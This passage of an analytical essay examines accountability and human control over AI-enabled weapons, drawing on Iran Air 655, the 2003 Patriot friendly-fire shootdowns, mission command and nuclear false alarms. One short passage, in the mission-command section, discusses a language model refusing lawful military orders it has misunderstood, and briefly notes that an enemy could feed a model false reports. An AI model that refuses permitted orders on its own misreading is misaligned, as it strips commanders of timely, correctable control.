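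Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the dead. He thinks that we treat enemies like vermin if nobody answers for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that nobody is at fault in some accidents, but he objects to weapons whose nature makes this the usual result, which he thinks is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

The programmers may have warned the buyers, as the developer did. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience may do things they could not predict or control. Sparrow compares them to parents, whom we do not blame for what their children do after leaving home. He thinks a machine could be punished only if it could suffer in ways that would move us. Such a machine would deserve as much concern as a human soldier, which would defeat the purpose of sending it to war in a soldier's place.

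The premise about the commander is harder to defend. Sparrow grants that if a weapon is merely inaccurate, the officer who fires it is responsible for the misses, as with artillery. But an autonomous weapon selects its own targets, and he thinks that at some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer for its choices. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too young to be responsible for their decisions but whose commanders do not fully control them.

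Sparrow's comparison of autonomous weapons to child soldiers may work against him. Most people blame a commander more for what his soldiers do if they are children, because he should never have sent them into battle. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the same journal, argues that Sparrow's case rests on an incoherent assumption. It does seem odd to treat a machine as enough of an agent to relieve its makers of blame, but not enough of one to be blamed itself.

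Sparrow did not think the weapons of 2007 had reached this point, and a drone that matches shapes against a list of launchers probably has not either. An AI agent that weighs a campaign's goals and proposes its own plan is closer to what he described, and Hegseth's January strategy calls for agents of roughly this kind. Sparrow also saw that human approval would not fully remove the problem. If a pilot shoots at an icon that an AI system has wrongly marked as hostile, it is unclear how responsible the pilot is for the mistake.

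### Answering for the choice to deploy

The most natural reply is that the commander is accountable for choosing to use the machine. Filler thinks any accountability gap results from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. It is wrong to use a system in a place where nobody can predict its behavior well enough, whatever it then does. Similarly, a driver who knows the brakes are bad is to blame for a crash, even without foreseeing which pedestrian the car would hit.

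This reply works well when the risk was unreasonable, but less well when a commander sends a thoroughly tested weapon to a suitable place and it still kills a family. He can be accountable for the deaths, but it is hard to say what he did wrong.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This would make punishment fairer, because the person agreed to the risk, and it would give a general who accepted responsibility a strong reason to demand more tests. But people can agree to face the consequences of a mistake they didn't make, so victims' relatives who want the person at fault to be punished would still have no such person. A general whose superiors expect a signature may also not be agreeing freely.

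Crootof (2016) explains in *War Torts* that a war crime requires someone to act wilfully, which usually means with intent or recklessly, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. A reckless person knows that something terrible may happen and goes ahead anyway. A programmer who designs a weapon to attack civilians is guilty, and so is an officer who sends a weapon into a city knowing that it cannot tell soldiers from civilians. It is harder to hold anyone criminally responsible for an atrocity that nobody intended or recklessly risked.

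Command responsibility doesn't help there, because a robot cannot have the mental state that a crime requires, so there is no subordinate's crime for the commander to prevent (Human Rights Watch, 2015). Even if courts ignored this, prosecutors would have to show that the commander had some warning. Human Rights Watch also asked whether one robot's unlawful act would count as a warning about every robot of the same model. It probably should if the robots run identical software, since every copy has the same flaw. But if the developer has updated the program since the first incident, the commander may reasonably have thought that the update fixed the flaw.

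Some lawyers would solve this by making negligence a war crime. Crootof opposes the idea because deadly accidents are so common in war that "every commander would be a war criminal". Prosecutions would then look political, or nobody would bring them.

But this gap is mostly in international law. As Crootof notes, American military law already punishes people who kill through culpable negligence, and Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for negligent war crimes. If the commander in the invented strike had received two reports of destroyed pipe lorries that week and changed nothing, American military prosecutors might well have a case, though military authorities would still have to be willing to charge one of their own officers.

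### War torts

Another reply is that a state is responsible for the actions of its armed forces, whichever individual carried them out. International law already requires states to make reparation for violations attributable to them. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, also addresses the accountability gap through state responsibility.

Crootof would build on this rule with what she calls "war torts". A tort is a wrong, such as careless driving, for which the victim can claim compensation even if nobody goes to prison. A war tort would be a serious violation of the law of war for which a state has to pay. Crootof proposes strict liability for autonomous weapons, which means victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless. Proving carelessness by any of the programmers, manufacturers or officers involved would be almost impossible.

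Strict liability would also give a state a reason to launch fewer drones, as well as to make them safer, because it would have to pay for every accident. If it had to pay only for carelessness, it could meet the required standard of care and then launch as many drones as it liked without paying for the accidents.

States have often been willing to pay but not to admit fault. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay the families $61.8 million. According to Crootof, the United States never admitted fault, and the Navy never publicly punished anyone. She thinks states mainly resist the moral blame, and might accept a duty to pay if it were clearly separate from guilt.

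The proposal has some weaknesses. States would have to pay only for violations, and the strike on the farmhouse may not have been one. Courts must judge attackers on the information reasonably available to them, so a court could find that the strike was a lawful mistake. Because the proposal covers only autonomous weapons, a state could also avoid strict liability by having a person spend five seconds approving each target. And compensation may be too cheap to change anyone's behaviour. Between 2001 and spring 2007, the United States paid about $32 million to civilians its forces had injured in Afghanistan and Iraq, or to the families of those killed.

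Crootof's later article, also called *War Torts* (2022), argues that the law of war has a built-in accountability gap with or without AI, because nobody is liable for harm that was lawful and unintended. If a pilot using no software had mistaken the pipe for rockets, the family might have had no claim either.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that AI created the accountability gap, but AI can still widen it. Suppose a force makes 20 mistaken strikes a month, and investigators find someone to blame for 15 of them. New software halves the mistakes to 10, but investigators find someone to blame for only 2, so the strikes with nobody found to blame rise from 5 to 8. If accountability is a condition of fighting justly, as Sparrow believes, the software has made things worse in one important way, though most people living near the targets would presumably still prefer it because it reduces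 mistaken strikes.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, investigators and journalists often find someone to blame, but it may be the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the people who operate automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation, even though the operator may have had little control over what went wrong.

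One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a critical tank, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make mistakes, but the designers had left out the gauge, and the plant's managers had ignored a recurring blockage and skimped on valve tests.

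In the invented strike, the operator is the obvious crumple zone. He fired, his name is in the record, and the manual included a warning to be careful at dusk. Automation bias makes him easier to blame, because an investigator can always say he should have doubted the machine. The commander who gave him 40 seconds can say that a human made the final decision. Filler describes a similar pattern in which junior staff take the blame while senior leaders say they lacked knowledge or control.

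Keeping a human in the loop, as Bradley promises, ensures there will be someone to blame after a bad strike. Whether that person deserves the blame depends on the time, information and freedom to refuse that the commander gave them. It would be fairer to hold whoever sets the time limit responsible for what reviewers miss because of it.

### How tempo weakens accountability

The Institute for National Strategic Studies, a research centre at the US National Defense University, points out that a faster pace does not reduce anyone's duty to answer for an attack. But speed can make that duty much harder to enforce.

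Writing down the reasons for each decision takes time. In the earlier example of 20 reviewers and 1,000 targets a day, each target got 14.4 minutes. If a reviewer spent three minutes recording why the target was valid, that would use about a fifth of the time available, or two thirds in the busiest hours, when each target got 4.5 minutes. Commanders under pressure will probably accept a record that contains only a name, a time and a ticked box.

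Fast operations also spread decisions across many people. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, published a hypothetical example in 2026. An Australian commander receives a strike recommendation from an ally's AI model. The ally's intelligence staff, none of whom the commander has met, spent 16 hours studying the target. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the Australian legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. In that time, the commander has to ask whether they are working to the ally's standard or Australia's.

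That strike goes well. If it had gone badly, Australia would have wanted an explanation from a commander who could not fully audit the model, and another country would have owned most of the evidence. The Cove's article argues that Australia has published no clear standard for such decisions and that each commander has to improvise a procedure. It reminds officers that they can say no, which is good advice but hard to follow with 90 seconds to decide.

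Dividing oversight can scatter responsibility further. Another proposal from the Institute for National Strategic Studies would split oversight among the people who design a system, the commanders who set its mission, and the field supervisors who can override it. Each group knows something the others do not, but after a bad strike each can blame the other two unless someone has written down beforehand who was supposed to catch which mistake.

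Even a willing witness may be unable to reconstruct the reasons for a decision. A reviewer who sees dozens of targets a day is unlikely to remember a particular one six months later. The program may also have changed, especially if the force installs new models every few weeks, and the new version may label the same picture differently. Crootof notes that even the designers of a neural network may not be able to tell why it acted as it did. A language model can generate a fluent explanation afterwards, but it may have little to do with what produced the original answer.

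### How machine logs could help

Software can keep far better records than people do, without slowing anyone down. A log can store the picture the operator saw, the version of the program, its confidence score, the age of the map data, and the time of each click. Filler argues that an AI system can leave a more objective trail than a person deciding under stress, because it can record which information it used and which options it rejected.

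For the strike on the farmhouse, a basic record might show only that the operator approved a launcher at 18.42. A full log could show that he looked at the picture for 31 seconds, and that the system had data showing the map entry was three years old but did not display its age. It could also show that the commander had cut the review time on Tuesday and had opened a report about destroyed pipe lorries on Wednesday. The entry about the report would matter most to a prosecutor, because it is evidence of what the commander knew.

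Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability. Even a perfect log has no effect unless someone reads it and has the power to act on it. It also records what was on the screen, not what the operator thought. A log that covers only the last minute before a strike may even strengthen the moral crumple zone, because it will contain a lot about the operator and nothing about the people who built the system or set the time limit.

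The logs of a strike are likely to be classified, and some may sit on a contractor's or an ally's servers. A force that holds the only copy can delete it, lose it or release only the parts that make it look good. An independent investigator would need a complete copy that nobody could alter, and the model version used that evening so that testers could run the same picture through it again. They would also need the commander's earlier orders about where the unit could use the program and how long each review should last, because those orders had already settled much of what the operator could do when the lorry appeared.

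## Authority given in advance in air defence and mission command

Commanders made some decisions ahead of a fight long before they had AI. Air defence crews and ground troops both rely on advance authorisation, in which a commander permits a system or a subordinate to act within set limits. Deciding before the fight gives the commander more time to think.

### Why a ship has only seconds

An anti-ship missile can fly a few metres above the waves, where the curve of the earth hides it from radar. A ship's radar 16 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 4 metres when it is about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives about 80 seconds later. A missile three times as fast takes 27 seconds.

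Eighty seconds may be enough for an officer to check one missile. But if eight arrive together and each check takes 20 seconds, the officer gets through only four of them. Air defenders call this a saturation attack, and it is the main reason they have weapons that fire unless somebody stops them. (The Department of Defense exempts supervised defences against such attacks from the senior review in Directive 3000.09.)

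The US Navy's main defence is Aegis, a combination of radars, computers and missiles on its cruisers and destroyers. Its settings range from manual to automatic, though published accounts name them differently. At the manual end, operators carry out each step of an engagement. In the semi-automatic settings, software works out how to hit the target, but a person has to act before a missile leaves the ship. In the most automatic setting, usually called Auto-Special, Aegis fires at anything that meets the crew's criteria unless somebody intervenes. Crews enter these criteria beforehand as rules about things such as a target's speed, height and direction. The Navy also calls these rules "doctrine", but the software applies them without the judgement that ordinary doctrine requires.

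The Phalanx gun fires at whatever gets past the ship's missiles. It has its own radar, which detects fast objects coming towards the ship, and it fires several thousand rounds a minute. The radar tracks the outgoing rounds as well as the target, so the gun can correct its own aim. It is effective to about a mile, which a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers in little more than five seconds. Nobody could approve each burst in that time, so the crew instead decides when to switch the gun to automatic.

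The US Army's Patriot system defends bases, troops and cities against aircraft and ballistic missiles. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot will not fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

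The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Few other objects were likely to be at that height, and in a nuclear war people would have tolerated a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. Studies that Hawley worked on before Patriot entered service in 1984 suggested that the automatic mode was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it coped badly with unusual or ambiguous cases. At first the Army told crews not to use it. After crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came to trust it far more than Hawley thought wise.

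### Weapons control status and command by negation

Commanders also use a weapons control status to specify how sure all crews in an area must be before they fire.

| Status | When a crew may fire | If nobody can identify an aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | At anything it has not identified as friendly | The crew may fire |
| Weapons tight | Only at targets it has identified as hostile | The crew must wait |
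| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a direct order | The crew must wait |

Commanders set the weapons control status in advance so that crews know what to do when in doubt. Weapons free makes sense when every aircraft in the area is expected to be hostile, and weapons tight when friendly aircraft are returning through it. Commanders can set a different status for each type of target, so a battery might be free to fire at ballistic missiles but not at aircraft. Crews keep the right to defend themselves under every status.

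The US Navy also uses a practice called command by negation. An officer with a delegated task, such as defending a group of ships against aircraft, tells the commander what they intend to do and goes ahead unless the commander forbids it. The ships can therefore keep shooting if the radio breaks, which they couldn't do if the officer needed approval for each action. A human on the loop has much the same role as the commander, with a machine in the officer's place. In both cases, the veto is useful only if the person holding it can see that something is wrong in time to object.

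### Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Its crew had reasons to be nervous. An Iraqi jet had mistakenly hit the American frigate *Stark* the year before, killing 37 sailors, and new rules of engagement stressed that captains need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. Intelligence reports had warned of an Iranian attack around the 4 July holiday. Iran had also just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a shared military and civilian airport.

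Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 10.17 local time, 27 minutes late. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Early on, an operator briefly saw a military identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and he announced an F-14. The code may well have come from a military plane on the ground, because he had left his equipment pointing at the airport for almost 90 seconds after the airliner took off. The airliner itself sent a civilian code throughout. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the identification.

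Captain Will Rogers told the task force commander that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed but told him to warn it first. The commander had no usable live data link to the ship, so he could not check the identification himself. The crew sent repeated warnings but did not make clear which aircraft they meant. The airliner's pilots were busy with the climb and probably were not listening to the distress frequency.

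At 20 miles Rogers had permission to fire but waited, because the ship had detected no radar signals from a fighter. Meanwhile one of his guns had jammed, and the ship, travelling at 30 knots, turned so sharply to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off the consoles.

In the last minute, a sailor tracking the aircraft repeatedly called out that it was descending and speeding up. The display at his station would have shown it climbing. Rogers's air warfare officer passed the reports on without checking the readout in front of him. He later testified that he had worked with these sailors, knew they were reliable and had "no reason to doubt them". Rogers had been focused on the gunboats and had less than a minute to decide whether to fire. He turned the firing key, and two missiles hit the airliner eight nautical miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet and still climbing, killing all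 290 people on board.

The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that August that the inquiry had rejected Iran's accusation that the United States shot the plane down deliberately. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked well and its data were accurate. Navy medical staff suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit. Fogarty recommended no punishments. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, gave the air warfare officer a letter of censure anyway, but the defense secretary overruled him.

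Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mistake mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, since a hostile aircraft could still have attacked from that height. He also thought the crew would have acted much the same without the mention of an F-14, because they had already labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile". If Crowe was right, the crew could have read every screen correctly and still killed 290 people. The most important mistake would then have been the earlier choice to assume that an aircraft that did not answer was hostile.

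Fogarty nevertheless recommended leaving the rules of engagement unchanged. The large screens that captains watch could not show live altitude, so he asked the Navy to consider adding it. He also asked for the identification equipment to follow a moving aircraft automatically. He proposed clearer radio warnings, exercises in which some incoming drones fly like airliners, and routes that would take commercial flights across the Gulf above 25,000 feet, where a crew would be unlikely to see them as a threat. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

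An engineer had asked for something similar more than a decade earlier. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) traces the accident partly to RCA, the company that developed Aegis. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam, argued for an indicator of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. His managers replied that the display had little room, that the radar might not measure the change well, and that the Navy had never asked for it. Operators therefore had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper during a battle.

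Ding also describes a possible mix-up over track numbers, the labels that Aegis gives to radar contacts. Another American ship was tracking the airliner under a different number. The software may have automatically switched to that number and then given the old one to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier. Anyone on the *Vincennes* who asked about the old number would then have got the altitude of the Navy plane, which was descending. Fogarty found that no two aircraft had shared the airliner's number, but this does not rule out a crew member using an old one. The mix-up is unproven, but it would explain why several people reported a descent.

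### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot's main task was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended and destroyed at least eight. Their job did not generally include shooting at aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

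In the early hours of 23 March, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait for one of these missiles and shot it down, killing both airmen. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* concludes that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power, although it seemed to the aircraft's crew to be working. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the ministry also listed Patriot's criteria for classifying targets, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training as key factors. The Patriot crew was inexperienced, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, and had about a minute to decide. US Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules, and found no negligence (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

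Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy's and destroyed it with a missile, but no one was hurt.

Commanders now wanted another check before Patriot fired. Hawley explains that they left the system in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only that the crews should prepare, but Patriot was in automatic mode and fired once a launcher was ready. The interceptor, searching for a ballistic missile, instead hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

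Central Command took more than 20 months to publish its findings on White's death. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries had misidentified the jet and that soldiers had violated launch procedures. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at battalion headquarters because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation was unjust, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that White's father, a former combat pilot, did not blame the soldiers either.

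In Iraq, two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% that the US Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The Defense Science Board blamed a largely automatic way of operating, in which crews learned to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but Patriot faced nine missiles while the coalition flew 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, there were potentially millions of chances to misread a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce two mistaken attacks.

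Patriot's officers were poorly prepared to catch these errors. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied" after 12 years of training mostly for ballistic missiles. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft had also performed badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

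After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, took away the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. This made another mistake less likely. But a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get an answer from the Air Force, so the batteries could no longer do much of their job. No more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

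The Army also added checks on engagement decisions and taught crews how to question Patriot's classifications. Hawley is only partly satisfied, because courses had barely lengthened and soldiers still moved to other jobs before mastering this one. In tests of new software, crews kept making the same sorts of mistakes when events did not follow the script.

### Good data and bad data

On the *Vincennes*, the crew misread accurate data from the ship's system, which seems to support relying more on machines. But Patriot's software misclassified friendly aircraft and its crews trusted it, which seems to support relying on machines less.

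But accurate data alone would not have saved Iran Air 655. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. If the crew had put it in its most automatic setting, with a rule to fire at any aircraft that flew towards the ship, came within ten miles and sent no friendly code, it would have shot down the airliner even with accurate data. A rule against firing at climbing aircraft would have prevented this, but somebody would have had to think of it beforehand, and an Iranian pilot who learned of it could have exploited it.

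Putting a person in charge of a machine like Patriot is also not enough, since people took part in both fatal shootdowns. American air defence systems have had to operate under "positive human control" for decades, but Hawley complains that officials often consider the requirement met if there is "a warm body" at the controls. He thinks people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in within a minute. More training would help, though he no longer claims to know how much would be enough.

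A stricter weapons control status would probably not have saved the airliner or the Tornado, because the crews that shot them down believed they were defending themselves. Any force that allows self-defence risks this mistake, and no force could reasonably forbid self-defence. Forces can reduce the risk by giving crews better ways to recognise friendly and civilian aircraft, such as the safe return corridors that the Defense Science Board recommended.

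These problems persist. On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit a second. Both aviators in the downed jet ejected safely, according to Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incident to many problems, some of them systemic.

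### Mission command

Armies also save time by giving permission in advance, but they traditionally give it to people. Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits, and lets them decide how to do it. Prussian officers developed the idea in the nineteenth century, when a rider might need hours to carry a question to headquarters and bring back the answer.

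Suppose a captain has orders to destroy a rocket launcher north of a town by noon. Her commander has explained that the intent is to let buses evacuate the town safely by the north road. He has also forbidden her to cross the river or fire on any farm. At eleven she learns that the buses are leaving by the south road instead, and that a second launcher is heading there. Her radio doesn't work. She gives up on the first launcher and goes after the second, staying on her side of the river.

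The captain disobeyed the letter of her order to serve its purpose, which the Army calls disciplined initiative. Her initiative was disciplined because she kept to the limits and would have asked first if she could have. It would have been undisciplined if she had crossed the river because she saw a tempting target there.

The U.S. Army's 2019 manual on mission command lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. The Army wrote them for people, and some apply to machines much more than others.

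A force can test how well a machine performs a task, but a machine that performs it well may still fail to recognise when the task is called for. Patriot was very good at hitting ballistic missiles, but it also misclassified friendly jets as missiles and shot them down. An officer who shoots that well can usually also tell a missile from a friendly jet, or at least knows when to be unsure.

Trust between a commander and a weapon runs only one way. Soldiers are willing to report bad news partly because they trust their commander to forgive an honest mistake, and a weapon has no such trust. Hawley advises building trust in a machine gradually, through experience, and separately for each kind of situation. That is hard if the force installs a new model every few months, because the commander's experience is with the old one. Trust between people can also be misplaced, as when the air warfare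 officer on the *Vincennes* believed a false report because he trusted the sailors who made it.

Shared understanding is partly possible, because a commander and a machine can work from the same map and the same list of friendly units. But the commander also needs to know what each command will make the machine do. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the officer thought "ready" meant prepared, while in automatic mode it amounted to permission to fire. Two people might have cleared this up with a question. A system could also be designed to warn, "If you make this launcher ready, it will fire at once," and every system of this kind probably should be.

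AI has changed most in its ability to use a commander's intent. Older weapons cannot use a statement of purpose, so someone has to translate it into speeds, heights and boundaries. A current language model can read the captain's orders, detect that the buses have changed roads, and suggest going after the second launcher. It may do this as well as a good staff officer. A force would have to test whether it still does so when the enemy feeds it false reports about buses, though the enemy will keep inventing new kinds of deception.

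Mission orders suit machines fairly well. A commander can tell a drone to search a valley for launchers until one o'clock and let it choose its own route. Limits can work better with drones than with people, because a drone has no anger or fear that might drive it past them. But it will stay within them only if its navigation works and its designers have built the limits in properly.

Disciplined initiative is the hardest principle to extend to a weapon. The Army wants the captain to depart from her instructions when they no longer serve their purpose. Under Directive 3000.09, however, a weapon that cannot keep to its limits should break off the engagement or seek operator input. A force could reasonably let a machine use initiative to do less than its orders allow, such as holding fire when a school bus appears. Letting it choose new targets that seem to serve the commander's purpose is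 much riskier. Limiting the machine to restraint would lose some of the benefit of mission command, since the captain in the example was most useful when she changed targets.

People still make almost all decisions about which risks to accept. Software can estimate that a strike has a 5% chance of hitting civilians, but a commander has to decide whether 5% is acceptable. The captain also risks her own life when she chases the second launcher, which gives her a reason to think carefully. A drone lacks that reason because it has no life to lose, although Arkin argued that this also makes it easier to have the drone hold its fire.

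### Where the comparisons break down

Ships have defended themselves with automatic guns for more than 40 years, but this does not show that armies could use similar weapons on land, because the guns have an easier task. They face few kinds of target and can hit them only within about a mile, while a drone that hunts for launchers may search a valley of similar-looking lorries. Patriot's troubles began with a smaller change than the move from ship guns to such drones, when the Army took logic from a system that worked at the edge of space and used it among friendly aircraft.

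Defending a ship also differs from hunting for launchers because the enemy chooses when to attack. If the crew waits until it is certain, the missile hits the ship, whereas a force looking for launchers can often try again later. The two cases are more alike when a launcher is about to fire on a town, though the drone still has to tell launchers from lorries.

The main difference with mission command is that the captain can refuse an order, and the law requires her to if her commander tells her to shell a house full of civilians. A language model can also refuse, but the Anthropic case showed that officials are much less comfortable with that. Their concern is reasonable, because a model may misunderstand a lawful order and refuse it, and there may be no time to argue. But removing its ability to refuse also removes a safeguard that officials expect from every officer.

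The captain can also face punishment. If she crosses the river without good reason, she may lose her command or go to prison, and she knows this when she decides. A force can withdraw a faulty drone from service, but that prospect doesn't make the drone more careful. Its commander therefore has to set more detailed limits for it than for her. He can tell the captain to "avoid the farms" and expect her to work out that this includes a farm missing from the map, or a barn where families have taken shelter. For the drone, he or its designers need to anticipate such cases before launch, or have it stop and request instructions when it meets one.

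## Nuclear command and the risk of escalation

Governments' nuclear doctrine puts control ahead of speed. A captain whose radio has failed can act within limits that her commander set beforehand, but governments are much more reluctant to let anyone fire a nuclear weapon that way. Many of their safeguards deliberately make a launch slower or more difficult.

### Always and never

Nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it, and never by accident or without such an order. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma, as described in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks. Reliability matters because a threat to retaliate is less convincing if the enemy thinks the weapons may fail. But a measure that helps with one demand often hurts the other. For example, a lock on a warhead stops a thief, but it also stops a loyal officer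 who cannot get the code. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear accidents, wrote that American commands "have been asked to do the impossible", as quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

Under the American two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. Each of the two people present must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the underground centres that control Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second pair in another centre must do the same before a missile will launch.

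Coded locks, which the Pentagon calls permissive action links, keep a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code from higher command. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962, after members of Congress had visited a base where a single young American sentry guarded allied fighter planes armed with nuclear bombs. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong codes.

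Britain gives more weight to ensuring that its submarines can always retaliate. Their crews can launch without a code from London, so an attack that destroyed the government would not disarm them. Each new prime minister writes the submarine commanders a letter of instructions to be opened only if that happens. President Eisenhower also authorised some senior American commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. Giles David Arceneaux, a political scientist, argues that states endanger stability when they delegate this power to lower commanders early in a crisis. The British letters avoid part of that problem because they take effect only after the government has been destroyed.

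### The minutes available to a president

The pressure to go faster comes mainly from launch under attack, the option of firing missiles before the enemy's arrive. Winnefeld (2019), a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explains that the United States wanted to be able to respond before an attack destroyed most of its nuclear forces and their command system, and perhaps killed the president. Missiles in silos are the main concern because they cannot be moved.

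A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. American satellites detect the heat of its engines within about a minute. Ground radars detect the warheads much later, when perhaps 15 minutes remain. Officers want confirmation from both kinds of sensor because the same fault is unlikely to affect both. If the missile crews then need 5 minutes to receive an order and launch, 10 minutes are left for briefing the president, discussing the options and deciding. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in less than 15 minutes, leaving almost no time for a decision.

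Waiting for the radars therefore takes about half the flight time. A president could skip that check and decide from the satellite data alone, much as a commander could skip the second drone pass over the farmhouse.

Winnefeld thinks everyone would be safer if a president had the option to delay the response and see whether any warheads exploded. Submarines at sea make waiting possible because an attack on the silos would not touch them. But the United States might lose its silo missiles if it waited, and enough of the command system would have to survive to send the order. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, also wants the modernisation of that system to put more emphasis on control and avoiding accidents.

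### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American warning centre in Colorado, the Pentagon, and the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training scenario had got into the live warning computers. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without President Carter on board. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing, and ended the alarm within minutes.

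On 3 June 1980 the screens again showed incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. This time the numbers kept changing, with 2s appearing where there should have been zeros, and different command posts saw different totals. The sensors had again detected nothing, and engineers later traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip.

The best-known false alarm happened in the Soviet Union just after midnight on 26 September 1983. A siren went off in a warning bunker and the word "Launch" flashed on a screen (World Economic Forum, 2018). The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, saw satellite reports of one American missile and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that he did not trust the new satellite system. Soviet radars never detected anything. Sunlight reflecting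 off high clouds had triggered the satellite warnings.

Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm even if he had passed it on as real. But tension was high. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. The crew of the *Vincennes* expected an attack and misread accurate data as signs of one, while Petrov expected any real attack to be huge, which helped him reject false data.

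Some invented figures show why independent sensors matter. Suppose the daily chance of a real attack, which every sensor would detect, is 1 in 100,000, and the daily chance that a given warning system raises a false alarm is 1 in 1,000. If one system sounds an alarm, the chance that the attack is real is about 1%. If two independent systems sound alarms on the same day, it is about 91%. But in a crisis where the daily chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, a single alarm is as likely to be real as false, so a fault that officers would calmly investigate in peacetime becomes much more dangerous.

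The three command posts in 1979 all received the same bad data, so they were not independent. An AI model that combined satellite and radar data into one assessment could save the president several minutes, but a flaw in the model could mislead everyone at once.

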